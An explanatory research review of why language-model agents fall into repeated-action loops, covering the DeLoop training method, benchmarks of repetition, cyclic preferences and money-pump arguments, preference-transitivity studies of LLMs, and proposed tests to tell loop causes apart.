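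Some of the repeated calls may have been reasonable. Chen and colleagues count a repeat as a loop if it returns the same result as before, which the agent can't know in advance. With the full history, 8.9 per cent of Qwen3-8B's actions were repeats that returned something new and 6.6 per cent were repeats that returned the same thing, so most repeats gave the agent new information. With summaries, the figures were 10.7 and 24.8 per cent, so most repeats returned nothing new.

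In other cases, the agent may have had the record in its context without recognising it. Serval's ledger test, in which the model had to say whether it had already seen each record's code, provides some evidence for this. The model missed 11 of 220 codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier, and 20 of 80 it had seen 150 steps earlier. CodeGym tasks allow at most 30 rounds, so the short distances are the relevant ones there. The model rarely missed a repeat at those distances, but its instructions told it to look for repeats, and the test doesn't show whether it would do so without being told.

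### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues developed DeLoop to change the agent instead of its history. The method creates training examples from the agent's own runs.

1. Let the agent work on training tasks and mark every looping action.
2. For each looping action, find the first later step in the same run at which the agent made a different call that was not itself a loop.
3. Train the model to prefer this later action to the looping action, given the history that preceded the loop.

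In one run, an agent counting clusters of servers on a grid searched for an unvisited server three times. It got the same coordinates each time because it hadn't marked that server as visited. It later marked the server, and this became the action to prefer over the search, which became the action to avoid.

The training uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for learning from pairs of better and worse outputs. Write x for the history, y⁻ for the looping action and y⁺ for the later one. If π is the model in training and π₀ is the original model, the loss for one pair is

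L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β sets how strongly the pair counts. The loss falls when the later action gains probability relative to the looping action, compared with the original model. Nobody has to know whether the run succeeded, and in fact 82.6 per cent of the pairs came from runs that failed.

The table shows the results for agents with summaries.

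| Model | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.00 → 4.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.28 → 8.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.54 → 8.82 |

The 8-billion-parameter model now loops about a ninth as often, but it also takes less than a third as many steps, so it has fewer chances to loop. The improvement is smaller among runs of similar length. In runs of 11 to 20 steps, for example, the loop rate fell from 69.1 to 29.2 per cent.

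An agent can reach a very low loop rate by giving up. With a higher learning rate, the same training produced a loop rate of 0.7 per cent, but the agent stopped after 1.6 steps on average and solved only 19.3 per cent of the tasks. Chen and colleagues explain the trade-off with a simple inequality. Suppose the context doesn't show whether the agent has already made a call, so that each working step has a chance of at least δ of being a loop. An agent that takes W such steps per task then makes at least δ · W looping actions on average. To keep that number below ε, it needs

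W ≤ ε / δ

If δ is 0.2 and the goal is at most one looping action in ten tasks, the agent can take only half a working step per task. To loop less while doing the same amount of work, the agent has to lower δ by getting better at telling new calls from old ones.

Qwen3-8B seems to have learned both to make this distinction and to stop sooner. When the record of a call was missing, the trained model repeated the call in 20.7 per cent of samples, compared with 53.3 per cent before training. It probably learned to avoid the kinds of calls that tend to end in loops, since it could not have read a missing record more carefully. This was not just a general drop in repeats, because the trained model still made more than four times as many repeats at points where another try was reasonable as at looping points.

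The researchers also examined what the trained model did instead of looping. They took 250 points where an agent had looped and recorded the next action under greedy decoding. Training reduced the share of looping actions from 15.6 to 6.0 per cent and raised the share of cases in which the agent declared the task finished from 3.6 to 24.0 per cent. The share of the later, better action from the training method stayed at about 20 per cent.

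### When the agent sees nothing better to do

That increase suggests that some agents loop because they have run out of useful actions and don't stop. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained model finished within four steps on average. Both models solved 30.1 per cent of their runs on these tasks, but the trained model took 2.7 steps on average and the untrained model took 13.0. Often the untrained model could have just given an answer, right or wrong, instead of continuing.

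Before training, the model also had no clear preference between looping and moving on. At the same 250 points, it gave the better action a higher probability than the looping action 49.6 per cent of the time. Pipis and colleagues described how a model can take an easy step back because the right step forward is hard to identify. The near-even split fits that explanation, though Chen and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

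Zenkri and Brock (2026) propose a related explanation in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, that an agent repeats itself because nothing in its surroundings changes. They studied the Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another in a hidden way. The agent has 20 attempts to free a particular part. If it tries to move a blocked part, the box looks the same as before.

In a simulated version of the puzzle, Zenkri and Brock gave GPT-4o false feedback with a certain probability. For example, when the agent moved a part, they might tell it that the part had not moved. The agent solved the puzzle in 23.3 per cent of trials with correct feedback, and almost three times as often with 40 per cent false feedback. The share of trials with repeated action sequences was about 80 per cent with correct feedback and about a quarter lower with 40 per cent false feedback. They suggest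 that correct but unchanging feedback gives the agent no new signal to try something else, while false feedback can break the loop by accident.

Their measure of looping makes this hard to confirm. They counted a trial as looping if any sequence of three or more actions occurred twice. With four parts and 20 attempts, an agent that chose at random would meet this definition in roughly three-quarters of its trials, so a rate of 80 per cent isn't much above chance. Trying the same parts in the same order can also be sensible, since a part that was blocked earlier may have come free.

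The direction of cause is also uncertain. An agent that solves the puzzle sooner makes fewer moves, so it has fewer chances to repeat a sequence. False feedback may have helped the agent by making it explore, with fewer repetitions as a by-product. Zenkri and Brock treat the loops as a possible explanation and note that GPT-4o is no longer a leading model.

Another benchmark shows that agents also keep repeating themselves when a better action is available. For *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected snapshots of situations in which an agent had already repeated actions, then had other models choose the next step. They kept only snapshots in which the context contained enough evidence for a correct decision. A language model then judged whether the chosen action clearly ignored that evidence.

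| Model | Clear failures after a repetitive history |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 59.1% |

A good option existed, so the lack of one can't explain these failures. The models may have copied the repeated action or overlooked the evidence against it. They may also have failed to work out what to do instead, even though the context made that possible.

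In the Qwen2.5 family, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the failure rate by only four percentage points, a much weaker effect than Schmied and colleagues saw with their buttons. Reasoning may matter more than size. DeepSeek's reasoning model failed in 21.3 per cent of cases, compared with 41.7 per cent for its ordinary chat model, although both evaluations were incomplete because some histories were too long for the models.

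The benchmark doesn't measure how much the repetition itself contributed. For that, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to test the same situations with the repeated actions removed. The judge agreed with human ratings in only about three-quarters of a sample.

### From the first repeat to the tenth

The deletion test in DeLoop and the copying test with Gemma 2 concern different stages of a loop, which is why their results seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues compared one record of a call with none, while Schmied and colleagues compared many copies of an action with few. The first record gives the agent important information, that it has made the call and what the call returned. A sixth record adds almost no information, but it adds another copy of the action.

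A rough calculation from the deletion test illustrates how these two influences might combine. The first record lowered the probability of a repeat from 48.8 to 3.3 per cent, which divided the odds by 28, from about 0.95 to about 0.034. If each further copy doubled the odds, which is an invented figure, five more copies would multiply them by 32 and more than cancel the effect of the first record. With six records of the same call in its context, the agent would be slightly more likely to make the call again than with none.

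If copying works like this, it would rarely start a loop but could keep one going. A lost record, a missed observation or a lack of ideas would produce the first few repeats. Pipis and colleagues gave self-reinforcement a similar role in reasoning models.

There is little evidence that copying in agents grows stronger as copies accumulate. When Qwen3-8B had the full history, looping actions made up 2.3 per cent of its first five steps and 13.9 per cent of steps 15 to 19. Copying that grows stronger would produce this rise, but later steps also have more earlier calls to repeat, and only the harder tasks last that long. In the larger Gemma model, up to 100 copies didn't make copying more likely. Varying the number of copies in the deletion test would be the natural way to find out, but Chen and colleagues did not do this.

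None of these studies divides its action loops by cause, so how many come from each cause is largely unknown. DeLoop comes closest, by comparing calls that were still in the context with calls that weren't. Of the runs with summaries in which Qwen3-8B looped, 56 per cent repeated only calls that had dropped out of the context, and for most of these a missing record is the likely cause. The other 44 per cent repeated at least one call that the agent could still see, and nobody has established why. With a full history, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 per cent of runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 44.0 per cent, and nobody has established the cause of these loops either.

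## What would a cycle among preferred options look like, and do language models show one?

Some of the unexplained loops in agents could in principle come from cyclic preferences. An agent with such preferences would keep changing course even if it had a perfect record of its actions and never copied its history. Philosophers and economists described cyclic preferences long before language models existed, and several groups have recently measured how often the models' choices fit this pattern.

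### Preferences that form a circle

An agent strictly prefers B to A if it ranks B above A. Strict preference is transitive if an agent that prefers B to A and C to B always prefers C to A. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, set three conditions for a rational ranking. Strict preference must be transitive, indifference must be transitive, and for any two options x and y, the agent must prefer x, prefer y or be indifferent between them, and only one of these can be true.

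Cyclic preferences break the first condition. No scale of value u can represent them, because it would need u(B) > u(A), u(C) > u(B) and u(A) > u(C), which together imply that u(A) is greater than itself.

Each preference in a cycle can look sensible on its own. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, Mr S. can become a full professor for $5,000 a year, an associate professor for $5,500 or an assistant professor for $6,000. He would give up $500 for one step in rank, so he prefers full to associate professor and associate to assistant professor. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because he thinks the $1,000 difference in salary matters more than rank.

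The backup log from the first section has the same structure. Suppose a backup takes 10 minutes and 90 gigabytes with setting A, 14 minutes and 70 gigabytes with B, and 18 minutes and 50 gigabytes with C. The agent picks the faster setting if the times differ by more than five minutes, and otherwise the one with smaller files. It prefers B to A and C to B because each pair differs by only four minutes, but it prefers A to C because A is eight minutes faster. These preferences form a cycle even though the rule is fixed and involves no randomness.

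### Three trades and a fee

The department head in the example charges Mr S. $25 for each change of job. In a version of this money pump with round numbers, an agent starts with option A and 10 units of money, and each trade costs one unit.

| Trade | Why the agent accepts | What it has afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A for B | It prefers B to A | B and 9 units |
| B for C | It prefers C to B | C and 8 units |
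| C for A | It prefers A to C | A and 7 units |

The agent has lost three units and is back at A, where the trader can start again. The agent accepts these trades only if each improvement is worth at least one unit to it. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another would pay at least some small amount for it, so a trader can always find a low enough fee. A single fee on the last trade is enough. The payment doesn't have to be money, as long as the agent ends up worse off in some respect it cares about and no better off in any other.

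So the pump doesn't need a trader. If the backup agent can change the compression whenever it likes, and each change takes ten minutes of work, it loses half an hour each time it goes around the cycle. It will continue until ten minutes are worth more to it than one of the three improvements.

Economists look for similar losses in shopping records. Say that coffee costs 5 and tea 4 in the first week, and the prices are the other way round in the second. A shopper who buys coffee in the first week and tea in the second pays 10, but could have had both for 8 by swapping the weeks. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) points out that a money pump in such data is a sign of inefficient spending as well as a weakness that others could exploit. (The shopper may of course have wanted coffee that week.)

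Returning to the start isn't always a loss, though. Someone who walks around a lake ends up where they began and doesn't regret the effort. *a confusion about preference orderings*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about an agent that is content to cycle through A, B and C forever. The agent may prefer that history of the world to one in which it stays put, and its preferences among histories may contain no cycle. A decision-level cycle therefore doesn't prove that the agent's preferences are cyclic. For example, a backup agent that wants to test every setting in turn would also come back to A.

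### An agent that looks ahead

The agents described so far treat each choice as if it were the only one. An agent that knows the whole series of trades in advance can do better.

Suppose the trades are A for B, B for C and C for A, with a fee only on the last one. Gustafsson reasons backwards from the end. At the third trade, the agent would pay the fee, because it prefers A to C even with the fee. At the second, it can keep B or end up with A minus the fee, and it prefers B. So it accepts the first trade, declines the second and keeps B, which it prefers to the A it started with. If a fourth trade would take it from A to B again, the agent declines the first by the same reasoning.

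One reply to this objection is to change the offers. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz describes a persistent trader who can exploit even an agent that looks ahead. In Gustafsson's version, the trader repeats any offer that the agent declines, up to a total of three. But the argument assumes that the agent would still trust its own future rationality after making an irrational choice, which is doubtful. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this assumption with a pump in which every choice the agent should make ends the series. Such a pump can consist of three offers:

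1. Pay one unit to keep A, and the offers end.
2. If the agent declined, it can swap A for C, and the offers end.
3. If it declined again, it can swap A for B or keep A for free.

At the third offer, the agent would take B, since it prefers B to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between C and B, and the agent would take C. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus one unit and C, so the agent pays the unit. It could have kept A without paying by declining all three offers, but it knows it wouldn't decline them all.

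An agent with cyclic preferences and good foresight may never go in circles. For example, a backup agent might spend an hour locking its compression setting so that it can't change the setting later. Its log would show one hour spent oddly, but no cycle. A log without cycles therefore doesn't rule out cyclic preferences. An agent that does keep going in circles because of its preferences is probably also short-sighted.

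Gustafsson also rejects the reply that a rational agent could escape a money pump by sticking to a plan. Explaining how money pumps work does not settle what they prove about capable agents.

### Why two options aren't enough

An agent that switches back and forth between A and B can't be following a fixed strict preference. If it prefers B to A, it will move to B and stay there. To go back willingly, it would also have to prefer A to B, which contradicts the third condition of Davidson and colleagues. A cycle produced by fixed strict preferences therefore needs at least three options.

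Indifference could explain why an agent switches between two options when switching has no downside, but not when it has one. If the agent keeps switching despite a downside and isn't choosing at random, its preference probably changes over time or depends on the situation. For example, it may care most about speed just after a slow backup, and most about space just after a warning that the disk is full. It would then have a good reason for each switch and still waste a lot of time.

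Davidson and colleagues suggest treating an option at two different times as two options if its value to the agent has changed. B after a slow backup and B after a disk warning would then be separate items in the ranking, and the contradiction would disappear. However, anyone free to split options this way can explain away any cycle. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference.

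A related problem is that choices happen one after another, so each may reflect a ranking that is rational at the time. Davidson and colleagues would therefore rather think of a preference as a lasting disposition, and of particular choices only as evidence of it. If Mr S. had changed his mind about rank and salary after his second choice, his three choices would not show that his preferences were irrational.

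### Cycles that come from noise

Random choices can also look like cyclic preferences. If a model answers "A or B?", "B or C?" and "A or C?" by tossing a coin, the eight possible sets of answers are equally likely. Two of them are cycles, one in each direction, so cycles appear 25 per cent of the time.

They also appear if the model has a transitive ranking but sometimes departs from it. Suppose it ranks A above B above C, and each answer follows this ranking with probability p, independently of the others. A cycle arises if only the answer about A and C is wrong, or if only that answer is right. The total probability is

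p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p = p(1 − p)

This is 9 per cent when p = 0.9 and about 1 per cent when p = 0.99. So an observed cycle rate of a few per cent can occur without cyclic preferences.

Repeating the questions helps separate the two explanations. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, a classic study of human choices, Tversky (1969) used the rule that if a person chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they should also choose A over C at least half the time. A person who has a fixed ranking but makes occasional errors will still follow this rule, as long as they answer each question correctly more often than not.

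But a person whose ranking changes can break it without ever having cyclic preferences. Imagine someone who spends a third of the time with each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. They choose A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time and C over A two-thirds of the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, therefore argue for a stricter standard. Any transitive ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so for any mixture of such rankings,

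P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The person with three changing rankings is exactly at this limit. An agent that followed a real cycle 90 per cent of the time would reach 2.7. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined data from Tversky's study and more than 20 others, and found that much of the supposed evidence for intransitive preferences was compatible with transitive ones.

Language models often favour an option because of where it appears in the question, and repeating the same question doesn't fix this. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If the questions are "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", its answers form a cycle every time, even at a temperature of zero. If the last question is "A or C?" instead, the cycle disappears. A researcher has to ask each question in both orders to detect this bias.

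### Cycle rates in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes came from a list of 500 and included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times with the options in each order, at a temperature of 1, and combined the answers into a probability. They then drew random groups of three outcomes and estimated how likely the preferences were to form a cycle.

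The probability of a cycle fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1 per cent for the largest. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that gives every outcome a utility with a normal distribution, so that the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is its variance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This fitted the choices of larger models better.

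A rate below 1 per cent is far below the 25 per cent that coin flips would produce. It is about what we would expect from a model that followed a transitive ranking in 99 per cent of its answers. The decline with size is harder to interpret, because larger models were also more decisive and less affected by the order of the options, and less noise would by itself lead to fewer cycles. We therefore can't tell from the trend whether smaller models had real cycles or merely answered more randomly.

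Random groups of outcomes are also an easy test, because cycles like Mr S.'s require options that differ by small steps in two respects, and a pet parrot and a property law differ in almost every respect. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used options more like his. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation as a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning beforehand.

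Buchanan and Foster presented every pair in both orders and corrected for position. They scored a group of three portfolios only if the first two answers formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and counted how often the third answer was consistent with that chain, in this case A over C. A model that answered at random would score 0.5. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same family or developer.

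| Smaller model | Score | Larger model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.957 | Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.983 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.994 | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | GPT-4o | 1.000 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 |

The figure for Claude 4.5 Haiku is uncertain, because the paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score of any model. Larger models did at least as well as smaller ones in all four pairs. But Google's Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) scored 0.968, slightly below the older Gemma 2 (9 billion), which scored 0.986.

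For the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster read the model's scores for the two options directly instead of sampling answers, so random sampling can't have caused the few violations in these models. In Qwen3-8B, about 4 per cent of the chains closed into a cycle, and running the same questions again should give the same result. These may be the best candidates for real preference cycles in any of the studies, though they could easily involve portfolios that the model was almost indifferent between.

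The same models' choices depended heavily on how the question was presented. When both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one position. Adding a third portfolio with worse return and risk than either of the others also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't, so the instability shows mainly when two options are close. An agent that sees two close options in a different menu each time could switch between them, even if its corrected answers are almost perfectly transitive.

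### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two answers from other models is better. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether such judgments are transitive. They took answers from three models to the same instruction and had a judge compare each pair in both orders, at a temperature of zero.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 3.98 per cent of cases were non-transitive when the three models differed clearly in quality, and 8.45 per cent when all three were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.87 and 22.86 per cent regardless of the gap in quality, not far below the 25 per cent that coin flips would produce. Xu and colleagues suggest that this weaker judge couldn't tell good answers from bad ones and relied on biases such as favouring an answer for its position. Position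 bias contributed to the violations but wasn't the only cause. *ELSPR* (2025), a paper on training better judges, notes that earlier attempts with six prompts had helped little.

The measure is strict because it counts even a narrow 49 to 51 result in the wrong direction as a full violation. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models they compared, so most of the violations for single instructions seem to have been small or to have cancelled out. Both judges are now old models.

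A model can satisfy transitivity, a fairly weak requirement, and still be inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a given person would pay for various items. If the person would pay 30 for a kettle and 20 for a toaster, they should pay 10 to exchange the toaster for the kettle. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers.

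An agent that traded on inconsistent amounts could lose money even with a transitive ranking. Suppose it would pay 15 to swap a toaster for a kettle, and would also buy or sell each item at the prices above. It pays 15 for the swap, sells the kettle for 30 and buys the toaster back for 20, which leaves it 5 poorer. However, the models in this study were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the result concerns the quality of their estimates more than their own preferences.

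### From answering questions to acting

All these results come from asking models questions, and a model's answers may have little influence on what it does in a task. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting various policies. A single ranking for each model and type of outcome predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing, and the choices also passed the researchers' checks for transitivity.

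The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, and were told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won. For each task, a model wrote one text for an outcome it had ranked highly and one for an outcome it had ranked low. Other models judged the texts without being shown which was which. The text for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do their best produced the better text in 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so they were able to improve their work.

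Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a consistent ranking in a questionnaire isn't evidence of a goal that motivates the model elsewhere. Similarly, a cycle in a questionnaire wouldn't show that an agent will go in circles. But their test was about effort. An agent picking a compression setting makes a choice much like those in the questionnaire, so its ranking could matter more there.

Some evidence suggests that models' rankings stay much the same when the setting changes. Mazeika and colleagues asked their preference questions after long passages from software-engineering tasks, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. But the models were still answering questions about preferences, not making decisions about the code.

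*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a test that comes closer to a task. The model gets a problem with a clear objective and several resources, in practice six cards drawn at random from a card game, and says which of two resources it would rather have. The researchers repeat this for every pair, look for cycles in the answers and then ask the model whether it wants to change its preferences to remove them. People often want to make such changes, and Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) quote an earlier observation that someone who notices this kind of inconsistency in their own choices is willing to correct it. A model that did the same during a task might go around the cycle once and then stop. In this test, though, the model only states its choices and never trades a card.

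None of these studies found an agent following a preference cycle during a task. The low cycle rates also give little reason to think that cyclic preferences cause most action loops. Qwen3-8B's portfolio choices rarely formed cycles, yet the same model looped in 29.0 per cent of its runs with a full history. The two tests aren't directly comparable, though, because a run includes many decisions and choosing a tool call differs from choosing a portfolio.

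## How can one tell which kind of loop an agent is in?

A log that reads A, B, C, A, B, C could come from an agent with cyclic preferences or from an agent that copies a three-step pattern from its context. Both agents would continue with A, B, C, so a researcher can't tell them apart by collecting a longer log. The researcher has to change something, such as the history in the context or the options on offer, and see whether the agent's next step changes.

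### What exact-match detectors miss

Most detectors only compare tool calls. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the source of the three-turn rule in the first section, flagged 12.4 per cent of the samples from Model F and 28.9 per cent of those from Model E.

Some of these flags may be false alarms. The agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" three times may have been playing a text game, where this could be the right way to walk three rooms north. The rule doesn't compare the terminal's outputs, so it can't distinguish this from walking into the same wall three times.

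The rule would also miss some loops, such as the one in the backup log or one in which an agent adds a space to its command each time. Seah and colleagues had a separate rule for the agents' written reasoning, which flagged two consecutive steps if their Jaccard similarity (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both texts) was above 75 per cent. This rule flagged 55.3 per cent of Model E's samples, nearly twice as many as the rule for calls. It flagged only 3.6 per cent of Model F's, so Model F often repeated a call without repeating its reasoning. In the backup log, the reasons at steps 1 and 2 share six of nine distinct words, or 67 per cent, so this rule would miss them too.

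People can judge repetition better than a matching rule can. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, examined 120 runs of three bug-fixing agents. They labelled an action a repetition only if it followed the same action and had no new effect, which would handle the "HEAD NORTH" example correctly. They also searched for recurring sequences of four actions, just long enough to contain A, B, C, A. But they first sorted the actions into eight broad kinds, such as searching and running tests, so all the changes in the backup log would probably be sorted into the same kind. Some recurring sequences are also a normal part of fixing bugs, such as changing the code, running the tests and changing the code again.

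A detector could instead record the state after each step and flag any return to an earlier one. It would catch the loop in the backup log at step 3, but it still couldn't identify the cause, which may lie outside the agent. On one set of puzzles, Seah and colleagues found signs of a faulty test environment in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. One puzzle's instructions referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and 4 out of 10 attempts failed because of this. An agent that keeps looking for "encrypt.txt" is in the same position as the agent in the search log. In another run, an agent announced on two consecutive turns that it was giving up because the system no longer responded. The rule for reasoning counted this as a loop, though the agent seems to have had no better option.

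### Seven tests and four causes

The table shows the results to expect from seven tests under each of four possible causes. For each test, a researcher saves the context just before a new lap, such as before step 4 of the backup log, then runs the agent from there many times with and without the change being tested. "Missing record" means the harness has dropped the earlier steps, so options the agent has already tried look new. "No usable alternative" means every option fails or looks equally poor, and the agent doesn't consider stopping.

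| Test | Copying | Missing record | No usable alternative | Cyclic preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete earlier turns but keep the current state | The lap stops or loses its order | Repeats continue or increase | The agent tries the same options again | Same next step |
| Reword earlier turns but keep their content | Exact copying weakens | Repeats continue | Little change | Same next step |
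| Relabel or reorder the options | The agent follows the old names or positions | It again tries options that look new | It tries the same options, perhaps in a new order | It follows the same options under their new names |
| Raise the temperature | It leaves the lap more often, unless the next step is nearly certain | More variety, but repeats continue | More variety, but no more success | Some random departures, then the lap resumes |
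| Track the probability of the repeated action over rounds | It rises with each lap, then levels off | It jumps when a record drops out | It may rise as other options fail | It is high from the first lap and stays level |
| Charge for each switch | Little effect | The agent pays when an option looks worth trying | It stops if standing still is free | It pays small fees but refuses large ones |
| Offer each pair of options in a fresh context | No cycle | No cycle | No cycle, often near-ties | The same cycle |

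Some of these predictions are uncertain. Deleting earlier turns removes a pattern the agent might copy, but also information it may need. Losing that information can cancel out the benefit or outweigh it, as in DeLoop, where an agent repeated a call far more often once the record of that call was gone. Rewording the earlier turns keeps the information, but it won't stop an agent that copies loosely by making the same point in new words.

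Relabelling requires a clear message that the names have changed. Otherwise, an agent that chooses carefully might also pick the wrong setting. A charge has to be something the agent has reason to care about, such as working time that the user asked it to save. It should apply from the first lap, because suddenly announcing a charge later adds new text, which could itself break a copied pattern.

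When an agent seems to have no usable alternative, a researcher can add one and see whether the agent takes it. Seah and colleagues did the reverse by removing a tool for running commands. The agents generally found a simple way around this, such as running the same commands through another tool. They sometimes called the missing tool anyway, probably because their instructions still mentioned it.

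### Which tests researchers have run

Researchers have tried four of the seven tests on agents, at least in part. Chen and colleagues deleted records in DeLoop. They also came close to the rewording test by replacing the record of a call with a plain statement of its result. Schmied and colleagues tracked a model's choices as they added copies of a button press to its history. Pipis and colleagues similarly checked whether the second-ranked option kept its place in their path-finding task.

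The temperature test is easy to run but does little to identify the cause, since a higher temperature produces more variety under nearly any explanation. When the temperature was raised from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's number of distinct tool messages rose by about 142 per cent, while its average score fell by about 39 per cent. Model F's results changed much less, possibly because its other settings already excluded unlikely tokens.

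Questionnaires about models' preferences commonly use relabelling, reordering and fresh contexts. None of the studies discussed here used these methods to find out why a particular agent was looping, and none charged a looping agent for switching, as happens in the money pump thought experiment. Other studies may have done either.

### Estimating the pull of the last action

A researcher can also try to estimate the influence of past actions from an agent's choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, developed the Preference-Behavior Model for this kind of problem. It combines a description of what an agent values with a description of how it departs from choosing the best option. Leaving out its other parts, the probability of action a is

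P(a) = exp(vₐ + b · Rₐ) / Σ exp(vⱼ + b · Rⱼ)

where the sum runs over all available actions j. The score vₐ is the value of the action to the agent, multiplied by a number for how closely its choices follow value (its precision). Rₐ is 1 if a is the previous action and 0 otherwise. A positive bias b therefore favours repeating the last action, and a negative one favours switching.

Suppose b = 2 and there are two options with equal scores. The agent repeats its last action with probability

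e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88

If the other option scores 1 higher, the agent still repeats its last action with probability e² / (e² + e), or about 0.73. The other option has to score 2 higher before the agent is as likely to switch as to repeat. When the options score equally, the agent repeats an action about 7.4 more times on average before it switches, so a log could show a long run of one action that the agent doesn't prefer to the other.

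Abels and colleagues applied the full model to three open language models with 27 to 31 billion parameters. Each one played games about shared money and resources with a scripted partner for up to five rounds. In every round, it received ten tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10, such as how many tokens to contribute to a common fund. For a player that cares only about its own tokens and has a precision of 20, a bias of 2 would make up for a loss of one token.

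The full model also allows for short-sighted planning, less weight on later rounds and occasional random choices. It predicted choices in unseen scenarios better than a version in which the players always planned perfectly. But that comparison removed all the departures from perfect choice at once, so it doesn't show how much repetition bias contributed. Abels and colleagues report no fitted values of b, only their starting assumption of a normal distribution centred on zero, so we don't know how strongly these models tended to repeat themselves.

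The formula would also need changes before it could explain an A, B, C pattern. An agent that copies this pattern never repeats its last action, so it would probably receive a negative b, as would an agent with cyclic preferences. In addition, the Preference-Behavior Model gives every outcome a single value, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences and would have to treat them as noise or a bias toward switching.

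### Why pairs in a fresh context tell the most

A simple solution to the first problem is to apply the bias to whatever the agent did the last time it was in the same state. An induction head would also favour that action. Suppose the agent in the backup log can either keep its current setting or move to the next one, from A to B, B to C or C to A. The table compares three invented agents from the second lap onwards.

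| Agent | Score for moving on | Bias from history | Chance of moving on with the history | Chance in a fresh context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only copies | 0 | 2 | 88% | 50% |
| Only follows cyclic preferences | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Does both | 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% |

All three agents produce the same kind of log, and no statistic computed from these later laps can separate them. They differ once the history is removed. A preference should survive this, but a copied pattern should stop because there is nothing left to copy. The last row also shows that a loop need not come from only one of these causes.

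This makes offering pairs in a fresh context the most informative of the seven tests. Deleting the history before step 4 has a similar effect, but it only shows what the agent does at A, and an agent that consistently ranks C over B over A would also move from A to B. The agent's choices on all three pairs are needed to show whether its preferences form a circle.

For the backup agent, the researcher would keep its normal instructions and tools but start without a log. The researcher would give the agent the backup time and file size for the current setting and one alternative, ask it to choose, and then test each of the other two pairs in a fresh context. Each pair would need to appear many times and in both orders, because noise and position bias can imitate a cycle. If an agent follows a real cycle in 90 per cent of its answers, 40 independent answers per pair are enough to put the sum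 of its three probabilities of choosing in the cycle's direction clearly above 2, the limit for transitive rankings (the standard error is about 0.08).

The fresh contexts also have to describe the same situation. If someone cleared a full disk partway through the log, mixing pairs from before and after that point could produce a false cycle. And if the agent cares about speed only right after a slow backup, questions that leave out the backup will miss that preference.

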